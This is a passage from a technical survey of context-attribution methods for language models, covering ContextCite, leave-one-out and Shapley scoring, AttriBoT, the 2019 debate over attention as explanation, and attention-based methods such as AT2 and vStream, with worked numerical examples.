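The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores, not only the highest. The experimenter draws new random removal vectors, adds up the scores of the sources each vector keeps, and ranks the vectors by this total. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between that ranking and the ranking by measured probability. In an invented example, the sentence on page 212 scores 2.5, the heading above it 0.5, and the pensions sentence 0.

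| Sources kept | Sum of scores | Measured probability of "2019" |
|---|---|---|
| Page 212 and heading | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| Page 212 and pensions | 2.5 | 0.66 |
| Heading and pensions | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Pensions only | 0 | 0.05 |

The rows rank in the same order in both columns of numbers, so the LDS is 1. If the last two probabilities were swapped, it would be 0.8. Because the LDS uses only ranks, a method can score well without predicting the size of any effect.

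### ContextCite against other methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four baselines on up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about a whole Wikipedia article), HotpotQA and a set of news articles to summarise. They tested Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out deletes each source in turn and scores it by how much the answer's log-probability drops. The gradient baseline measures how sensitive that log-probability is to small changes in the vectors of a source's tokens. The similarity baseline uses a separate model to compare each source's meaning with the answer's. The fourth baseline, average attention, came close to ContextCite in Llama-3-8B but did poorly in Phi-3-mini.

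With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all four baselines on both measures, and using 64, 128 or 256 removals could improve its results further. Leave-one-out would need far more removals on TyDi QA, because it removes each sentence in turn and the articles had 166 sentences on average and up to 872. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) later measured an LDS for ContextCite in Llama-3-8B of 0.97 on TyDi QA, 0.94 on news summaries and 0.87 on HotpotQA. HotpotQA may be hardest because its answers depend on combinations of sentences.

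The original experiments used short contexts by current standards. Every example had to fit in Llama-3-8B's window of 8,192 tokens, less than a tenth of the length of the water report. ContextCite was also less accurate, as measured by LDS, when the sources were single words instead of sentences, perhaps because an answer depends on more words than sentences, and because removing one word changes what the words around it mean.

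Both quality measures work by removing text, so they favour a method that does the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite's scores in two applications. In one, they asked Llama-3-8B whether its own answers were correct, and gave it either the whole context or only the sources that ContextCite ranked highest. The model separated right answers from wrong ones much better with the selected sources. In the other, they had the model answer again from those sources alone, and its answers improved on both question sets, even though the same sources had led to the original mistakes. They suggest that the model had often found the right sentences but misread them because of irrelevant text nearby. The scores therefore identify text that is useful for answering, although a good search for relevant sentences might bring some of the same benefit.

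### When two passages say the same thing

Suppose the year of the closure is on page 212 and also in the summary on page 3. The probability of "2019" is 0.9 if the model has at least one of these pages and 0.1 if it has neither. Leave-one-out gives both pages a score of zero, because deleting one leaves the other. A user would conclude that the report had no effect on the answer, although deleting both pages would lower the probability of "2019" to 0.1.

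A linear fit to all four cases gives a different result.

| Page 212 | Page 3 | Probability | Logit | Logit predicted by the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Kept | Removed | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Removed | Kept | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

When page 212 is present, the average logit is 2.2. When it is absent, the average of 2.2 and −2.2 is 0. The difference, 2.2, is the page's weight, and page 3 gets the same weight by symmetry. (LASSO's penalty would shrink both slightly.) ContextCite can detect the two pages because about a quarter of its random contexts lack both. For the same reason, it can beat leave-one-out on the top-3 and top-5 drops. Exact leave-one-out can't be beaten on the top-1 drop, since it tries deleting each source on its own.

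The linear fit identifies the right pages, but its predictions are wrong in every row. It gives the answer a probability of 0.25 with neither page, when the true figure is 0.1, and 0.75 with one page, when the true figure is 0.9. No choice of weights could fix this, because the second page adds nothing once the first is there, and a linear model has to add the same amount for a page whether or not the other is present.

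Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another way to share credit among passages. A passage's Shapley value is how much it raises the answer's score when added to the context, averaged over all possible orders of adding the passages to an empty context. In the example, whichever page comes first raises the logit by 4.4 and the other adds nothing, so each page averages 2.2. The simpler single-passage score is the answer's score given one passage alone minus its score given no context, which here is the full 4.4 for each page.

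The following table compares these scores with those for a case where the model needs both passages, such as when one page names the reservoir and another gives the year. In this case, the probability is 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 if either is missing.

| Score of each passage, on the logit scale | Either passage suffices | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 4.4 |
| Single passage | 4.4 | 0 |
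| Shapley value | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Linear fit | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Leave-one-out scores miss duplicate passages, and single-passage scores miss passages that support the answer only in combination. Shapley values and linear fits detect both kinds of passage but cannot distinguish between them. A user who saw two passages with scores of 2.2 would not know whether reading one was enough to verify the answer or both were needed.

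Shapley values also take a lot of computation. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies them to retrieved documents, notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents. Ten documents already give 1,024 subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of removals, using a linear fit that gives the most weight to nearly full and nearly empty contexts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's equal weighting identified more influential sources, especially with few removals.

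Equal weighting gives each source little credit when many sources repeat the same fact. If ten pages give the year, each page matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one random context out of 512. The linear fit would then give each page a weight of about 0.009, compared with a Shapley value of 0.44. With 256 removals, ContextCite would probably never sample a context that lacked all ten pages, so the removals would provide no evidence that any of the pages mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that linearity may fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest holding back a few removals to check the surrogate model's predictions.

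Passages chosen for their relevance to one question often overlap in this way. In experiments by Trinh and colleagues with Qwen3-32B, the segment that ContextCite ranked highest alone recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that segment from the full context lost only 7% of that gain, because the other segments could supply most of the same information.

A surrogate model can represent overlap if it has terms for combinations of sources. In the first case above, the logit is exactly

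$$-2.2 + 4.4v_1 + 4.4v_2 - 4.4v_1v_2$$

and in the second it is $-2.2 + 4.4v_1v_2$. The sign of the last term shows whether the passages duplicate or complete each other. The difficulty is finding the combinations that matter, since 1,000 sources have nearly 500,000 pairs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this by choosing which inputs to mask according to an error-correcting code, so that the pattern of results reveals the important combinations without a search through all of them. On movie reviews, HotpotQA and a set of reading problems that require counting and arithmetic, their surrogate models reconstructed the outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately. The price is a large number of runs. With their settings, an input of 1,000 parts takes more than 25,000, against 32 to 256 for ContextCite.

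### Cheaper ways to leave one out

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, approximate leave-one-out scores with a set of shortcuts that can be combined:

- Deleting a sentence does not affect the model's computations for the text before it, so the method stores and reuses them. This halves the work in theory and made it 1.6 times faster in practice.
- The method deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps only those with the largest effects, and then deletes sentences within them. On HotpotQA, the effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects.
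- A smaller model from the same family computes the probability of the large model's answer. The sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.
- The small model can also discard unpromising sources and leave the large model to score the rest.

Together these shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster in some settings, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. AttriBoT needed orders of magnitude less compute than ContextCite to reach the same agreement with exact leave-one-out scores.

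That comparison treats leave-one-out scores as correct, so a method gets no credit for finding duplicated passages. The high correlation between paragraphs and sentences also depends on the text. If a paragraph states the year twice, deleting the paragraph has a large effect, but deleting either sentence alone has none. Scores from a small model also may not apply to a larger one. A 70-billion-parameter model may have learned the closure date in training when a 1-billion-parameter model did not, in which case only the small model would need page 212.

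Results on the log-probability drop vary by model. On TyDi QA, Trinh and colleagues measured a top-1 drop of 64 for ContextCite and 39 for AttriBoT in Llama-3-8B, but 62 and 100 in Qwen3-8B. Since exact leave-one-out gives the largest possible top-1 drop, AttriBoT's smaller drop in Llama must come from its approximations or from a difference in how the two methods were run.

None of these shortcuts comes with a guarantee. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give an algorithm that provably estimates all the leave-one-out values at once. If a technical condition holds, the error is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ with high probability, and the number of calls to the model is

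$$O\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

This number does not grow with the length of the context. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm limited to the same kinds of calls can do better by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm replaces deletion with gradual fading. Each token has a number $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and every head multiplies its unnormalised attention to that token by $1 - w_i$, so $w_i = 0$ leaves the token unchanged and $w_i = 1$ removes it. The answer's log-probability is then a smooth function of these numbers. Its gradient at zero gives the effect of fading each token very slightly, but this can poorly predict the effect of deletion. If a head puts 99% of its attention on one token, fading that token by a tenth only reduces its share to 98.9%. The algorithm therefore also estimates the higher-order terms of the function's Taylor series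 by differentiating the gradient repeatedly in random directions. It uses its remaining calls for exact deletions of the tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

The condition, called stability, requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. If $T^{(r)}$ is the array of all Taylor coefficients of order $r$, its overall size must satisfy

$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every positive $B$, where $\alpha(B)$ does not grow with the context. The guarantee uses $B = 4$, so in effect the terms have to become about four times smaller at each order. The head in the example above fails this test by a wide margin, because the terms in the series for its attention share shrink by only 1% at each order. Strong retrieval heads concentrate their attention in much the same way, so the condition is least secure for the tokens that matter most.

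Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on one question with Llama-3.2-1B. The context had 12 short paragraphs, and only the seventh contained the answer, that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated. They used the gradient to identify the seventh paragraph, measured its effect by exact deletion, and applied the algorithm to the other 11. For those 11, the estimated size of the terms decreased over the first four orders. This is consistent with stability, but the algorithm's test excluded the decisive paragraph and provides little evidence about long contexts.

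They describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and at this size 12 deletions may well be faster. The constants in the proof are also large enough that an $\varepsilon$ of 1/16 and 99% confidence would require about 19,500 calls, each of which takes more computation than an ordinary run. That would be less work than deleting each of the water report's 100,000 tokens in turn, but more than deleting each of its 4,000 sentences. Far fewer calls may be enough in practice, and the experiment used only eight random directions per trial.

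### Whether removal is a fair test

Even if the effect of removing a passage is measured accurately, it may not show how the model used the full text, because deleting a sentence can change the meaning of its neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context stating that John lives in Boston, then that Charlie lives in New York, then "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John, so an answer about John could become more probable even though the deleted sentence was not about him.

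ContextCite is more prone to this problem than leave-one-out because it removes about half the sentences from each context. A version of the water report with every other sentence missing is unlike most documents a model has seen, and the model may respond to the disorder as well as to the missing facts. Leave-one-out stays close to the original text but cannot detect duplicates. Masking tokens avoids some of the disruption because the remaining tokens keep their original positions, but it doesn't fix the pronoun.

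Attributing one statement at a time causes a different error. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." from a context that gives the year of birth. ContextCite should trace the first sentence to the context. It may find no source for the second, because the first sentence stays in place when passages are removed, and the model can work out the age from it. The second sentence still depends on the context, but indirectly, through the first. Long answers that reason step by step contain many such statements.

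### What the model already knows

Removal effects are also small when the model doesn't need the removed text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found limited removal effects for every attribution method in tests on biographies, because models can produce plausible text from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had warned that this could happen with ContextCite.

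Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling what a model knew. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared each with its original version. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so these two models had clearly absorbed the material. Each of the 1,987 test questions came with six segments of text, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents the researchers had held back. GPT-4o rated the segments for relevance and joined them into one passage.

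They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM (which scores progressively smaller blocks of text) and TokenShapley (which compares the model's internal vectors for the answer and the context). After fine-tuning, scores from the first three shifted lower. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, presumably because it does not rely on the answer's probability. None of these methods uses attention weights, so the results do not show whether attention has the same weakness.

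The rankings also changed. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models' rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.3, so the lowest agreement was close to chance. Part of the change could come from fine-tuning itself, which does more to a model than add facts.

Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as a failure, because a segment that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model also knows the fact. For contributive attribution, however, a lower score is correct if the answer no longer depends on the segment. Even so, a user who sees a low score cannot tell whether the segment is irrelevant or is good evidence for something the model already knew, and a system that discards low-scoring text could discard the evidence needed to check the answer.

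The researchers then tested whether the scores could show which segments covered knowledge from training. They used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context and the original model could not. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a segment as a contextual source if it received at least an equal share of the total score, and as already known to the model otherwise. For the other two methods, they compared the scores with how well the model could answer without any context. The best result for any method and model was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

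This result is less surprising than it looks, because the fine-tuned model could answer all of these questions without context. Deleting a segment of either kind might therefore have little effect, and the differences between scores would then be mostly noise. The correct labels also record which collection a segment came from, not which source the model used for its answer. The experiment does show that a user cannot tell from these scores, converted to labels by these rules, where else the knowledge in a segment exists.

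Better estimates of removal effects would not help, as the two-page example shows if the model's memory takes the place of page 3. The probability of "2019" is 0.9 with or without page 212, and nobody can delete the memory to test what happens when both are missing. Leave-one-out, single-passage scores, Shapley values and the linear fit all give page 212 a score of zero. The user can at least check for this problem with one extra run without any context. If the answer is still probable, low scores don't show whether the model read the passage.

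In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) provide evidence about whether a model uses its context or its memory when both are available. They built a dataset of prompts based on Wikipedia in which the model could get a name from the text or from memory, but not both. They removed the name from the text if the model could recall it unaided and left it in otherwise. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal vectors which source an answer had come from. The probes reached an F1 score of up to 0.96 on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without further training, a linear probe was 92% to over 99% accurate on two other question sets.

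When the passage and the model's memory could each supply the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. If the probe is right, models usually read the answer from the text even when they don't need to. Passage removal would then give low scores to passages the model used, because the model could still answer from memory without them.

There is no independent record of the true source in these cases, and the probe may partly be detecting that the answer appears in the prompt. When Brink and colleagues supplied an irrelevant passage, the probe attributed 92% of known answers to memory, so it was not simply responding to the presence of a passage. But in their second test, the probe's score fell to 0.72 when an unrelated passage contained the answer's exact words, so the 87.1% figure could be too high.

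Kahardipraja and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using passages that contradicted the model's memory. Brink and colleagues object that such tests confuse where an answer came from with how a model resolves conflicts between its sources. A model that answers from the passage when it conflicts with the model's memory may still answer from memory when the two agree.

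## Predicting the effect of removal from attention weights

If attention weights could predict the effect of removing a passage, a user could get most of the benefit of the removal test with almost no extra computation. Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output before retrieval heads were named, and that debate still shapes how people use the weights.

### The dispute of 2019

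The models in this dispute were simpler than today's transformers. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running state. The network produced one vector per word, and a single attention layer gave each vector a weight. A final layer then turned the weighted sum of the vectors into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the prediction.

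Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights used in this way should at least agree with other measures of importance. They deleted each word in turn, recorded how much the output changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, τ averaged about 0.30, so the rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The averages on other datasets ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

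Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights would have changed the prediction. They kept the rest of the network fixed and shuffled the weights among the words, which often changed the output very little. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the altered ones on "was", with essentially the same prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where moving attention away from a few words that identified the disease did change the output.

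In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than of the original words. In models that classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The vector with the largest weight usually mattered more than a random one, but in 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the class.

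They then removed vectors one at a time until the class changed. Removing them in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than a random order. Ordering them by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each weight, often took fewer still. In 10 of 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as free-standing numbers and altered them separately for each text. A real model computes its weights with components that it trained together with everything else. They also argued that finding a second set of weights does not refute the first, because attention might provide one explanation among several. They proposed four tests:

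- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On a set of news articles, the F1 score barely moved (0.964 to 0.960), so attention was doing little there and shuffling it could prove nothing. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight copies of a model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. On notes from patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.
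- They gave the recurrent network's weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this model scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a whole network to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the attention patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. The new weights also made poor guides for the simpler model, which scored 0.503 with them on the diabetes notes.

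Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which matches what the model did. They conceded that the existence of alternative attention weights should concern anyone seeking a single faithful account from attention. Contributive attribution needs faithfulness, so this concession matters more here than their defence of attention.

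These experiments do not settle the question for a model with 1,000 heads. The old models had only one weight per word, so if that weight was misleading, there was no other to check. In a transformer, some heads may predict the effect of removal well while most do not. The old tasks also made attention unusually easy to manipulate. A film review contains many signs of its verdict, and the model reduces them to a single number, so many different weightings lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling the weights had a larger effect on questions about news articles, which have more possible answers.

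Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was misleading because each word's vector already contained information from surrounding words. When they used a network that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Transformers still have this problem because they mix information between positions in every layer.

### Averaging over every head

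Average attention is the simplest way to score passages from a transformer's many heads. It averages the attention weights over all heads and layers, then sums them over the tokens of each passage. It came close to ContextCite in Llama-3-8B but not in Phi-3-mini, so a user cannot assume that it works on a new model without comparing its scores with the effects of removing passages on that model.

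Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried attention rollout, an older method meant to account for the mixing between positions. If the answer puts a weight of 0.5 on one position, and that position put 0.4 on "2019" in the layer below, rollout multiplies the two and gives "2019" a weight of 0.2 by this route. It does this for every route through the layers, treating half of each vector as passing up unchanged from the layer below. ContextCite with 32 removals and plain averaging of attention weights both beat rollout in Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Rollout still averages the heads within each layer, so it doesn't separate useful heads from the rest.

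Averaging can fail even when a model's retrieval heads work perfectly. Suppose 30 of 1,000 heads each put half their attention on the sentence on page 212, and the other 970 each put 2% on the title of the water report. The sentence gets a total weight of 15 and the title 19.4, so the title ranks first.

### One coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, dealt with this by giving each head its own coefficient and fitting the coefficients to the measured effects of removals. They called the method Attribution with Attention, or AT2. For an answer $Y$ and a passage $s$, it first computes how much attention each head $h$ paid to the passage, averaged over the answer's tokens:

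$$A_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\sum_{x \in s} a_h(y, x)$$

Here $a_h(y,x)$ is the head's attention weight on token $x$ when the model generates token $y$. The passage's score is a weighted sum over all the heads in all the layers:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$$

If every coefficient $\theta_h$ is the same, this ranks passages exactly as average attention does. Training starts from that point and improves on it as follows:

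1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's own responses to them.
2. For each prompt, make 32 random removals, dropping each token with a probability of one half. A mask hides the dropped tokens from every head.
3. Run the model on each and record the probability of a sentence from the original response, converted to the logit scale.
4. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
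5. Adjust the coefficients to raise the correlation between predictions and measurements, and repeat for 1,000 rounds.

For each model, the removals take about 64,000 forward passes in total and are done only once. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per response, so the training takes about as much compute as using ContextCite on 2,000 responses. After that, scoring a new answer needs no removals.

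The two methods also differ in how many measurements they use and whether they reuse the fitted weights. ContextCite might fit 98 weights, one per sentence, to 32 measurements and discard those weights when the next question arrives. For a model with about 1,000 heads, AT2 fits about 1,000 coefficients to 64,000 measurements and uses the same coefficients for every answer.

A made-up example with two heads and two passages shows how fitting the coefficients helps. When the model answers "2019", head A attends mainly to the sentence on page 212, and head B to the sentence about staff pensions.

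| Passage | Attention from head A | Attention from head B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 212 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pensions | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Average attention ranks the pensions sentence first. Suppose that removing page 212 cuts the probability of "2019" from 0.72 to 0.05, and removing the pensions sentence has no effect. With coefficients of 0.9 for head A and 0.1 for head B, page 212 scores 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.28, and the pensions sentence scores 0.09. The last two columns of the next table give the total scores of the passages kept.

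| Passages kept | Probability of "2019" | Logit | Prediction from average attention | Prediction with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Page 212 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Pensions | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between prediction and logit is 0.62 for average attention and 0.95 with the new coefficients. Lowering head B's coefficient to −0.1 would raise the correlation to 1, because head B's negative contribution would cancel head A's small amount of attention to the irrelevant pensions sentence. AT2 needs many examples because coefficients that fit this answer perfectly might not fit any other.

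A correlation does not change if all the predictions double. AT2 therefore learns which passages matter more than others, but not how much the answer's probability would fall if one of them were removed. A score of 0.28 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other passages for the same answer.

### Accuracy, speed and transfer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to four tasks, using 400 examples from each dataset: summarising news, answering questions from Wikipedia articles, answering search queries from web pages, and HotpotQA. AT2 beat average attention and a gradient baseline on both LDS and the log-probability drop for the top five sources. It performed about as well as a separate surrogate model for each answer, built like ContextCite's with a substantial number of removals (they tried up to 256).

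This held even in Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. That model's attention weights evidently contained the information needed to predict removal effects, but averaging obscured it. In one example, the model was given an account of an American football game and generated a statement that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. AT2 and a surrogate model built from 256 removals both gave high scores to words about his field goals, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

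The coefficients also transferred to new material. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version of AT2 on examples of the test task and another on a general collection of instructions with accompanying texts, and the two performed similarly. Both versions learned from removals of single tokens but also worked when the sources were whole sentences. A developer could therefore train AT2 once for a model and then use it on new documents, at least for tasks like these.

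AT2's main advantage is speed. Fast attention implementations compute the weights in small blocks and never store them all, so AT2 may have to recompute the ones it needs from saved vectors. Even then, in tests with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass and about an eighth as long as one backward pass, which gradient methods require. A method that uses 32 removals would need more than 60 times as much computation as AT2.

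Another experiment tested whether the scores help the model answer questions from HotpotQA, where each question comes with several passages and only two contain the facts needed for the answer. As in the ContextCite experiments, the model answered a second time from only the highest-scoring passages. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the F1 score more than selecting passages with average attention or with a surrogate model built from 32 removals.

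AT2 beat the kind of method it learned to imitate, probably because 32 removals give only a noisy estimate for any one question, while AT2's coefficients draw on all 64,000. A surrogate model with 256 removals might have closed the gap, but the comparison did not include one. AT2's coefficients for this test came from HotpotQA's own training questions, so the result provides little evidence about transfer to other datasets.

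### Attribution to the model's own reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the answer may depend on that reasoning more directly than on the documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore defined a second task, thought attribution, in which the sources include sentences or tokens of the reasoning. The method is otherwise unchanged, because the reasoning is just more text that precedes the answer.

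They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Some test questions required calculations from a passage, such as adding up a player's points, and others asked for opinions on world affairs. The general training data for this task consisted of exam problems in law, logic and mathematics. AT2 again beat average attention and gradients and performed about as well as surrogate models built for each answer.

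In one example, someone asked how important it was that Copts and other religious minorities could practise their religion freely. The model's answer mentioned "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability". AT2 gave high scores to two places in the reasoning where the model had already written that phrase. The scores usefully show where the model drafted its answer, but not what led it to those three benefits.

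Answers about documents raise the same difficulty. If a model writes "the inspectors found the crack in 2017 and the reservoir closed two years later, so 2019", the final answer may depend on that line alone. A full account would have to attribute the answer to that line and then the line to the report.

*Tokengeist* (2026) does something similar for conversations in which a model acts over many turns. It traces an answer to earlier turns, then traces those turns in the same way. On TauBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, this raised the share of true sources found from about 20% to 80–90%. AT2 scored sources better than average attention did in both of the additional models with separately reported comparisons, Phi-4-mini and the same DeepSeek-trained Qwen model, but tracing in steps helped far more than using AT2 by itself.

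### Extension to images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han et al., 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. Its method, vStream, divides an image into 16 to 128 regions, such as objects or blocks of text, by grouping parts that a separate vision model represents similarly. It then averages each head's attention from a reasoning step to each region and combines the heads with learned coefficients. As in AT2, the training data came from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each. Training took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

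They tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using math and science problems, documents, code and general questions. The ranges below cover the four models' averages.

| Method | LDS | Log-probability drop, top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.3–2.8 |
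| vStream | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

A drop of 1.0 means that the probability falls to about 37% of its original value, and a drop of 0.3 to about 74%. Learned coefficients made attention roughly as accurate as AttnLRP, which took about 100 times as long. Average attention was weaker than its LDS suggests, because even random scores reached an LDS of 0.3. Random scores probably did this well because removing more of an image lowers the probability whichever regions are removed, so any set of positive scores predicts the results to some extent.

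Kang and colleagues also found that a weighted sum of the attention weights was enough. More complex networks with the same input were no more accurate, and 1,000 examples gave more than 90% of the best performance.

The coefficients transferred less well than AT2's. In one model, coefficients trained on a single category of problem had an LDS of 0.70 to 0.74 on that category and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. Training on a mixture of categories restored the accuracy. The general instruction data in the AT2 experiments may have worked so well because it already included a mixture of summaries, questions and requests to extract information.

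vStream is fast enough to show the regions behind each step while the model is still reasoning. Kang and colleagues used this to compare 1,500 successful chains of reasoning with 1,500 unsuccessful ones, and found that the important regions shifted more in the unsuccessful ones. In one test, how much the regions shifted in the first 30% of the reasoning predicted failure with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

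vStream's predictions also became less accurate about a fifth of the way through unsuccessful chains. Kang and colleagues treat this as a second early warning of failure. But they trained vStream only on examples the model had answered correctly, so it may simply work less well on reasoning unlike its training data. If so, the scores are least reliable when a model is going wrong, which is when users most need them.

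### Whether AT2 relies on retrieval heads

Cohen-Wang and colleagues cited the discovery of retrieval heads as one reason to expect that some heads would predict the effect of removal better than others. There is little evidence that AT2 gives retrieval heads its largest coefficients. In the football example, the head with the largest coefficient attended to words that were clearly relevant to the answer, and the head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to unrelated words, but they did not compare the coefficients with retrieval scores.

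In Phi-3.5-mini, AT2's large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, where retrieval heads also tend to be. In Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model, they were spread more evenly across the layers. So AT2 may use retrieval heads heavily in Phi-3.5-mini and a broader set of heads in the other two, or it may use retrieval heads in all three along with many other heads.

Even a full list of coefficients would be hard to interpret. To affect the scores equally, a head that rarely puts more than 1% of its attention on the context needs a coefficient 50 times as large as a head that often puts 50% there. If two heads always attend to the same words, swapping their coefficients doesn't change any prediction. Head B in the two-head example received a negative coefficient because it helped to cancel an error, not because it suppressed the answer. A large coefficient alone doesn't show that the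 model needs a head for retrieval, but disabling the heads with the largest coefficients would test this.

### Trained and graded on removal

AT2 is trained to predict the effects of removing context, and its main test scores measure how well it does so. Good scores still require generalization, because AT2 uses no removal results for the answer it is scoring. Coefficients learned from general instructions also predicted removal effects for news articles and search queries. The experiments show that attention weights contain enough information to predict what removal would do. They do not test whether removal correctly identifies what the model used, so answering that question would not improve AT2's scores.

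The method therefore has the same faults as removal, including poor handling of duplicated passages and of sentences whose meaning depends on their neighbours. The most serious fault is how it treats facts the model already knows. Trinh and colleagues point out that log-probability drop and LDS cannot expose this fault because both work by removing text, so a method can score a supporting passage near zero and still get a high grade. They propose judging passages by whether the model still answers correctly with or without them.

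Training on removals could even discard an advantage of attention. Suppose the model could answer that the reservoir closed in 2019 without page 212, but still reads the year there. A retrieval head would attend to the sentence, and its weight would correctly record that. Removing the sentence would change little, so training would count against the head's attention and could lower its coefficient. AT2's training also rewards only the ordering of passages within each answer, so it doesn't push every score down when no passage has much effect. A user would still see a passage at the top of the list.

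The HotpotQA test partly avoids this circularity because it checks whether the final answers are correct instead of measuring the probability of the original ones. It shows that AT2 finds useful passages. But a passage can be useful for a second attempt without having caused the first answer, so the test is better evidence that the passages are relevant than that they caused the original answer.

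Like ContextCite's linear surrogate model, AT2 cannot represent the effect of passages that matter only in combination. A limit specific to AT2 is that it gives each head the same coefficient at every position and for every answer. In effect, AT2 uses a constant where Gema and colleagues' logit contribution has a term for what the head writes.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a related problem. Attention helps produce the whole probability distribution over next tokens, not only the token chosen from it. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads will probably attend to evidence for both.

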